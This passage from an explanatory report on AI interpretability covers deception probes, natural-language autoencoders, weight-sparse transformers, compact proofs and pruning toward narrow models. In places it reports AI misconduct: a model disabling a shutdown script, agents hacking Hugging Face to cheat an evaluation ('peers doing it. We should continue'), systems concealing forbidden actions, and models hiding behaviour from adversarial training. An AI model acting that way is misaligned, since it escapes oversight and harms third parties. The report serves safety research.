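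The training examples can also be a problem. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might catch only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so score very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. Individual neurons can serve as detectors without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A monitored model might also learn to hide the activity that triggers the detector.

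### Does understanding models make them safer?

Barez and colleagues wrote their survey to answer this question, and their answer is roughly "sometimes". The model with the hidden vulnerabilities is one of the best examples in favour, because a probe could detect a trigger that behavioural tests might miss. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide that behaviour better.

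Internal evidence has been less useful to AI agents that investigate other models. Such an agent can read the other model's activations or ask it questions and study the answers. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which current tools for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got better results with a newer tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark in which agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also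 revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, even if they are false, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour by reading what it writes, without examining its activations. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after users had asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether to finish its maths problems first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

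Written reasoning was also revealing in a much more serious case in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, people will need evidence from inside the model in cases where reading the transcript used to be enough.

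#### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year it has shifted toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Another reason for the change is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

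Two of the leading teams have therefore moved away from full reverse engineering. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible. But in April 2025 Amodei felt the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability "in a big way", and his company's team has since turned to more modest goals.

#### False confidence

An inspection can also make people feel safer than they are. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. Suppose the team had thought there was a 50% chance that the model contained one, and that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere. The chance that the model contains one is now

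(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

So the team should still think there is a 41% chance of a deception circuit, but its report would probably reassure readers much more than that estimate justifies. Barez and colleagues want teams to state how much of the model they examined and to word their claims accordingly. In practice, it is often hard to say what counts as 30% of a model's computations.

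Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group (for example, one rotation followed by another makes a third). In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A year later, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. These networks were doing exact mathematics, which should be far easier to explain than giving medical advice.

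### Whether a frontier model has a useful summary

According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team at Google DeepMind still regards it as one bet among several. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant errors, and agents that use tools over many steps are much harder to analyse than a model that answers one question. The team also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to compete with frontier ones.

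Some sceptics go further and argue that a short, accurate account of a frontier model may not exist. Astronomers can calculate where the earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for a forest, where each event changes what can happen next. If a large model in a complicated environment is like the forest, the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it, and a complete map of its circuits wouldn't help much. These sceptics prefer simple restrictions on what an AI system can do, because a restriction can work even if nobody can predict the system in detail.

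Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* draws the opposite lesson from biology. Biologists have learned a lot about living things despite imperfect measurements, while researchers can record everything in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but the point about access is correct, and individual neurons now seem easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. However, access can only help researchers find a shortcut to understanding a network if one exists.

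A better reply is that people rarely need to predict everything. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a probe for cheating reduces a huge computation to one useful number. Partial understanding can lower the risk. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an inspection catches half of those, the two together miss 10%. The benefit is smaller if the models that the tests miss are also harder to catch by inspection, which seems likely for a model that is actively hiding something.

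### What would make limits unnecessary

Inspection would make limits unnecessary only if it were so reliable that people could give a strong general model broad powers because it had passed. That is a higher standard than lowering the risk.

Researchers would first have to measure how often the inspection misses a problem. They could plant faults in models and have inspectors look for them without knowing what they are. As with failure-free test runs, finding 59 planted faults without a miss would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the inspectors find at least 95% of such faults. But a miss rate of one in twenty would be far too high for a model that could cause a catastrophe, and faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

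The inspection would also have to keep up with new models. VandeHei and Allen report that every leading AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its models are doing. They quote Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

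Developers would also have to repair the faults they found. Barez and colleagues report that early methods for editing a model's knowledge substantially damaged its other abilities, although newer methods do much less damage. Steering often works less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to develop it, and a network may develop another route to the same behavior after researchers remove a harmful circuit. If developers can't repair the model, they have to withhold it, block some of its actions or restrict who can use it.

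Those are all limits, and misuse calls for limits too. An inspection might reveal that a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, but the model would be working as intended when it did so. The developer would still have to remove that knowledge or control access to it. For problems like these, better inspection would mostly help people choose narrower limits that give up less of what the model can do.

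## Does limiting a model make it easier to understand?

Better inspection could help people choose limits, and limits might also make a model easier to inspect. They often do for models trained on tabular data, as with additive models. For language models, it depends on what developers limit. Making a model smaller, giving it fewer connections and training it on narrower data have different effects.

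In the most direct experiment so far, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections inside small language models by forcing nearly all of their weights to zero while training them on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron slightly affects many others. The neurons of a transformer exchange information through the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. A neuron with very few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

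Training goes like this:

1. The model predicts each next token in some Python code, and the usual training algorithm adjusts all the weights.
2. In each table of weights, the program keeps the entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.
3. It repeats both steps throughout training. During the first half, it gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Suppose a small table of weights contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, and the training program may keep two of them. It keeps 0.9 and −1.2, the two farthest from zero, and sets the others to zero. The next update can still change the zeroed entries, and one that grows large enough replaces one of the two that were kept.

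To measure how easy the models were to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the job. It gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch, then adjusted the switches to minimise

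loss on the task + c × number of parts left on,

where c sets how much the program cares about size. When it switched a part off, it froze that part at its average activation, so the part no longer carried any information about the current input. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86. The remaining parts and their connections made up the circuit, and Gao and colleagues counted the connections. Fewer connections meant a more interpretable model.

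"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares a sparse model with a dense one that was equally good at predicting Python. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. It includes one attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Every token has a key and a value, and the current token also has a query. The head multiplies that query by each key to set how much attention each token gets, then adds up the values in those proportions.

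The circuit works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The final token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark.
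3. The head copies the value it finds there. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues think a researcher could understand this circuit without examples of the task. That would be very useful for safety, because people looking for a hidden fault usually don't know which task will reveal it.

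### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model does this by taking an average, whereas a programmer would count how many brackets are still open.

Each opening bracket activates a "bracket detector". An attention head then spreads its attention almost evenly over all the text so far, which gives roughly

depth signal = opening brackets ÷ tokens so far.

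A second head compares the signal with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the signal is high enough.

Anyone who knows this can work out how to fool the model. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has a signal of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Stray brackets cause the opposite mistake. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens has a signal of 0.1, but a comment with two more opening brackets could raise it to 3 in 12, or 0.25, and the model would close two.

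These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in their model. The full network got long nested lists wrong, and its errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the network close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although nobody had traced a circuit in them.

This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is. A test on short lists would have missed the fault, but the researchers knew where to look because they understood the mechanism. This also suggests that readable models too weak to deploy could help find faults that stronger models may share.

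Most circuits will be harder to read than these three, which Gao and colleagues picked because they looked simple. They spent about one researcher-day on each. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out of their simple account have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task.

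### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, with mixed results on a third. But some of the small circuits did not accurately reflect what the model was doing.

One of Drori's tests used a nonsense task, in which the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but 30 parts is still very few.

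Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The original model must have been using the first name, because it also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starting points. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many scored close to zero when the genders matched, so pruning had found a shortcut that the original model wasn't using.

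Drori blames the pruning method for these results and doesn't think they count against sparse training. A commenter on the post suggested that a large network has so many parts that a pruning program can delete important ones whose effects happen to cancel out, leaving a network that still gets the right answer. The commenter proposed deleting random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts, which would make such a coincidence much less likely.

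Drori also set deleted parts to zero instead of freezing them at their average. This usually gave smaller circuits but may have made the circuits less accurate. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace each "irrelevant" activation with any value it normally takes. The 16-fold difference could therefore change with a better pruning method. The account of bracket counting is better supported, because it correctly predicted mistakes in the complete model.

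### The price of sparse training

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. If a dense model cost $10,000 to train, an equally good sparse one would cost $1 million to $10 million.

Much of this comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little speed when the useful numbers are scattered among zeros. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues see room for better software and training methods, but argue that scattered connections can never be as efficient as solid blocks. They don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the strongest dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the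 models readable.

The team mainly wants to use sparse models for research. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside. The team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. One suggestion is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models.

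Researchers may also be able to connect a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated between their activations at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single. Applying the translated change to the dense model made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggested, but hadn't tried, training a bridged model on one important kind of text, such as deceptive answers. Developers could perhaps then study that behavior without having to explain everything the dense model does.

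### A larger model can be easier to read

These drawbacks suggest that making a model more interpretable makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues found this trade-off when they kept a model's total size fixed and forced more of its weights to zero. The model's circuits became smaller, but it predicted Python less well.

Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed had a different result. The larger model was both more capable and more interpretable, and the whole capability-interpretability frontier improved.

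Two things might explain this. Suppose a model has 1 million nonzero weights spread over 10,000 neurons, or 100 per neuron. With 40,000 neurons, the same weights would come to only 25 per neuron. Individual neurons can then be simpler, and there is less need for one neuron to do several jobs. The connections can also go in more places. Each time the number of possible positions doubles, specifying the position of one nonzero weight takes one more bit, so the same million weights can describe more complicated behaviour.

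The larger model loses less capability but needs more computing power, because the training program still calculates an update for every position in the network, including those it will set back to zero. This trade-off suits a hospital with one important task much better than a company serving a billion people.

### Size, connections and data

A small model has fewer parts, but each part can still be hard to understand. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a scale up to 14 to score the neurons of a language model with one layer, which is about as simple as language models get. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. That same year, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

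In a later, more direct test of size, Cammarata trained an improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly understand every version. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. The smaller models' concepts were therefore fewer and coarser, but not more muddled.

A smaller model can take much less work to understand because it has fewer necessary neurons to examine, but the difference depends on the model family. The 20-fold rise in necessary neurons described earlier came from the Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. inneratom-ai found smaller rises in the other families of dense models, including about sixfold in Qwen3, where the largest model has about 23 times as many parameters, and 1.4-fold in Granite, where it has four times as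 many.

Researchers have tested the effect of removing connections much more directly, and it does make circuits smaller. But whether it makes them easier to understand depends partly on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues also checked whether they could replace each activation in a circuit with "on" or "off" without hurting performance on the task. Such a circuit is easier to explain because the explanation doesn't have to distinguish weak activations from strong ones. For models of a fixed size, this replacement generally worked less well when fewer of the weights were nonzero. By this measure, removing connections made the circuits harder to explain, though the results were noisy.

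Developers could also limit a model by training it for less time. In the sparse models, training on more tokens improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This fits the simple trade-off between capability and interpretability, and it shows that adding capability through longer training can affect circuit size differently from adding it through greater width.

Researchers still know little about how narrow training data affects how easy a model is to understand. Gao and colleagues trained all their models only on Python, and 10 billion of the 35 billion tokens in their main dataset came from code designed to be especially simple and repetitive. They hoped this code would make interesting circuits easier to see in small models, but they never compared results with and without it. Drori also trained on simple stories. This is a serious gap for people who favour narrow tools,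 because many of those tools would be narrow in what they learned. The existing experiments don't show whether a model trained only on medical records would be easier to understand than an equally large model trained on everything.

### Explaining one weight at a time

If having fewer connections makes a model easier to understand, perhaps people can explain each connection individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this with four small models, two sparse and two dense, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026).

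They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers tested each rule by keeping the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss).

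Suppose the normal loss is 2.340 and removing the weight raises it to 2.350. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, recovery is 1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.010, or 0.9. The researchers also tried restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. If that lowers the loss to 2.349, recovery is 0.1. A weight passed if restoring it where its best rule applied recovered at least 0.75 of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 0.25. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text, since a rule like "always" would explain nothing.

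Many rules worked on the text they were drawn from but failed on other text. The researchers therefore retested each rule on ten new text samples and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
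| Sparse, simple stories, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The last column is the safest to use.

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The share of robustly interpretable weights was about six times higher in the sparse model. Pythia-70m did worst and had the broadest training data, but it differs from the other models in too many ways for us to conclude that the data made it harder to interpret.

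Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Among the weights that affected predictions most, roughly a quarter passed. The real share of understandable weights may be higher, because the rules could usually refer only to a few neighbouring words and couldn't easily describe a condition such as "inside an unfinished string". But a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, and a researcher would still have to find out what the weight does.

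Individual weights can show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds mostly to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, some for numbers with one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" would seem to be a complete explanation to someone who looked only at the neuron.

### Ordinary networks may already be readable

Recent studies of neurons cast doubt on an assumption behind the case for sparse training, that ordinary networks are too tangled to read directly. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

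Cammarata argues that many neurons looked incoherent because people saw only the end of a long development. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations people include, as Cammarata acknowledges. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. Tigges and colleagues went beyond labelling by testing whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, between text that would activate a neuron and random text. The model could also use a description to write text that activated the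 neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary writing. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the rest of the network.

Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers of a model. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them, though it would take longer than interpreting one neuron devoted to the fact.

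About 90% of neurons in one dense model have a main role, while only 0.4% of the weights in another passed the test. The models and methods differ, but the figures are also compatible, because a neuron in a dense network may add up thousands of small inputs. The total can then follow one concept even if no single input has a clear role.

Circuits can also be hard to understand even when each neuron is clear. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, explains that even perfectly readable features share the limited space of the residual stream. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear strongly connected, although the connection does nothing useful or is slightly harmful. These accidental connections are hard to tell from real ones by reading the weights. Sparse training largely removes this problem, since two parts can interact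 only through the few connections that remain.

Making a model understandable may therefore require giving up much less capability than sparse models lose. For some purposes, such as detecting a known concept, the neurons of an ordinary model may already be readable enough. Sparse models probably still have their greatest advantage in tracing complete circuits, though according to inneratom-ai, researchers at the AI lab Transluce showed in late 2025 that circuits made of ordinary neurons can also be small and faithful.

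### Proofs as a test of understanding

All of these studies need a way to judge whether an explanation is good. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the demanding standard that people who understand a model should be able to give a short proof of how well it performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this standard tests both the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, and that it works for explanations obtained by other methods.

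Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. If the two largest numbers in the list were 60 and 62, 62 got about 3.4², or nearly 12, times as much attention as 60, so the model output 62.

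The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This requires a lot of computation but no understanding of how the model works. Shorter proofs cover many lists at once by using facts about its mechanism, for example that the order of the numbers barely matters.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
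| Check the main paths through the network separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models were equally accurate in all three cases, and only the guarantee got weaker. An explanation always leaves some small, apparently random parts of the network unexplained. A proof must assume these parts combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Better understanding strengthened the guarantee; without one refinement to the analysis, the shortest proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9%.

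The worst case becomes much worse with more layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general bound of the form

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error,

where K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds at most 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten. A guarantee with that much possible error is worthless.

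Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. For the group networks, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length. This provides an objective way to choose between the rival explanations described earlier.

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* offers a more general method, which turns a crosscoder's description of a model's layers into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons but not yet for the whole model.

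Much of the remaining error comes from features interacting at the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for these interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, one of these crosscoders retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The penalty applies only to the crosscoder, which is a tool for describing the model, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

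*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves more modest claims, such as that the tokens an attention head attends to most stay the same for every input within a small range around a chosen one. These certificates don't require an explanation of the whole model, but they cover much less. A certificate for a short list of brackets, for instance, wouldn't cover a long one. Small size is an advantage for guarantees about a whole model, because errors have fewer layers in which to grow.

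## Can a model be made narrow without becoming weak?

Small models are easier to prove things about, but people will choose a small or narrow model only if it does its job well. Developers who want a model for law or medicine rarely build one from scratch. They usually take a general-purpose model and train it a little more, so the result still knows about unrelated subjects. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. They ask why it can be hard to train a strong narrow model from scratch, and why it is also hard to cut one out of a general model.

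### Learning a skill through simpler ones

The experiments use parity. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and otherwise 0. The list 1, 0, 1, 1 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so someone who knows only three of the four bits can only guess it.

The same problem is easier to solve in pieces. The first two bits, 1 and 0, have parity 1. The last two, 1 and 1, have parity 0. The parity of those two answers is 1, which is also the parity of the whole list. A network that can already compute the parity of each pair therefore has one easy step left.

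Michaud and colleagues built a larger version. Each input has 64 ordinary bits, but only 16 of them matter, and these are split into four groups of four. Four extra "control" bits determine which groups the network must use. If only one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of the four bits in that group. If all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which group.

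The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the 16-bit task. They trained another 40 on the 16-bit task alone, and none of them learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The successful networks usually needed fewer than 200 million examples, and only a fifth of those came from the 16-bit task.

The 16-bit task is hard to learn directly because there are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network doesn't try these one at a time, but it gets very little guidance, because one that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance. With the mix, it can learn the four small parities separately and then combine them.

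Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) could compute the small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. They learned much faster and more reliably than networks with a single hidden layer, of which only 19 out of 40 succeeded. But even single-layer networks did better when trained on the mix than when trained only on the 16-bit task, so the mix must also help in some other way.

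Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks have effects this strong. As a counterexample, they give self-driving cars, which developers don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Similarly, AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing only chess. Partial progress is also useful in most real skills, as when a translator who knows half the words produces half a translation. In this task, a network that has found half the bits does no better than chance.

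Even if the effect is common, a narrow model doesn't necessarily have to train on everything. The broad mix contained only the components of the target task, and a developer who knew the components of a real task could train on those and leave out unrelated material. But nobody has a list of the components of diagnosing rare diseases or reviewing contracts. A developer who isn't sure which parts matter has a good reason to include everything, and the result is a general-purpose model.

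### Why skills are hard to cut out

If broad training is unavoidable, developers could train a general model and then delete the skills they don't want. Deletion would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on networks that had learned two composite parities, trying to keep one and delete the other. Each composite was made of three smaller parities, and the two composites had no bits in common.

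For each neuron, they calculated

ablation score = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |,

using only examples of the skill they wanted to keep. They then pruned the network, starting with the neurons that had the lowest scores. Accuracy on the wanted skill soon fell, though a short period of retraining could restore it. The unwanted skill often survived in part as well. A little practice brought some of it back, which suggests that some of its machinery was still there. How much survived depended on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely.

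Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's skills separate. A skill can be spread over many neurons that each help with other skills too, much as overlapping features share neurons in superposition. Deleting a neuron then slightly damages several skills without removing any.

The researchers' remedy was to train the network further on the wanted skill while penalising it for every neuron it used:

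loss on the wanted skill + λ × (sum, over all neurons, of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)).

Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when weights are concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose a skill needs two weights, 3 and 4. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different neurons, but √(9 + 16) = 5 if they belong to the same one. Training therefore tends to gather the wanted skill into fewer neurons. Weights that serve only the other skill add to the penalty without reducing the loss, so they shrink toward zero.

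This worked well on the parity networks. The researchers could prune much more without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the other skill at any level of pruning.

### Pruning against distillation

Parity is an artificial problem, so Michaud and colleagues also tried handwritten digits. Their general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, using two layers of 1,200 neurons. They wanted a much smaller network that recognised only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. They compared four ways of making one:

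- training a small network from scratch on even digits;
- distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the probabilities a larger "teacher" gives. A teacher might rate a messy 8 as 80% likely to be an 8 and 15% likely to be a 6, which is more informative than the label "8";
- pruning the general network while applying the penalty;
- pruning it quickly according to an estimate of each neuron's importance, then retraining it.

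Both kinds of pruning reached the target with fewer neurons or fewer training examples than the other methods. Only aggressive pruning could reliably get below 25 neurons. The penalty was awkward to use because the results depended heavily on the settings, and it often worked best to cut the network down quickly and repair the damage afterwards.

They then tried to make language models that specialised in Python by deleting parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and retraining the rest on Python code. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models predicted Python substantially better than either alternative.

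The comparison favours pruning in one respect, because the pruned models started from weights Meta had already paid to train, while the others started from random weights. It is still the right comparison for someone who can download a general model for free, but it doesn't show that a narrow model is cheap to make if nobody has trained a general one first.

The most surprising result is that it hardly mattered which parts the researchers deleted. After a moderate amount of retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts least important for Python, so most of their recovery seems to have come from the retraining. Llama apparently has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that the researchers could find with this measure of importance.

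Michaud and colleagues tested the digit networks only on even digits and the language models only on Python, and they acknowledge that they did not measure which other skills survived. They showed that developers can make a general model smaller while keeping it good at one task, but not that the smaller model is narrow. For safety, what the model can no longer do matters at least as much as what it still does well. A language model that has lost random neurons might retain a good deal of its chemistry knowledge, or retraining on Python might have removed it.

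The researchers also scored the language models on how accurately they predicted the next token of Python code, which is easier than writing a working program. However, the researchers used a simple pruning method and did little tuning, so better methods might separate skills more cleanly.

Whether strong narrow models are broadly possible may depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model is mostly a huge collection of separate circuits, developers should in principle be able to move only the relevant ones into a small model. If it relies on a single general method for solving problems, a narrow model would need that method too, and might not be much smaller or safer. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably differs between skills. Recalling the dose of a drug may need very little of the network, while finding a fault in an unfamiliar program could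 draw on most of it.

### Specialists against general models

Narrow systems have done best in fields with plenty of their own data and a clear measure of success. Protein science is one such field, and AlphaFold has been the standard example of a narrow system that no general one could match. General models now compete in parts of that field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

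In one laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein structures.

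Results for other tasks come from the same article and from the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026):

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, separate experiment) |
| Building a protein around a given fragment, on a computer | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
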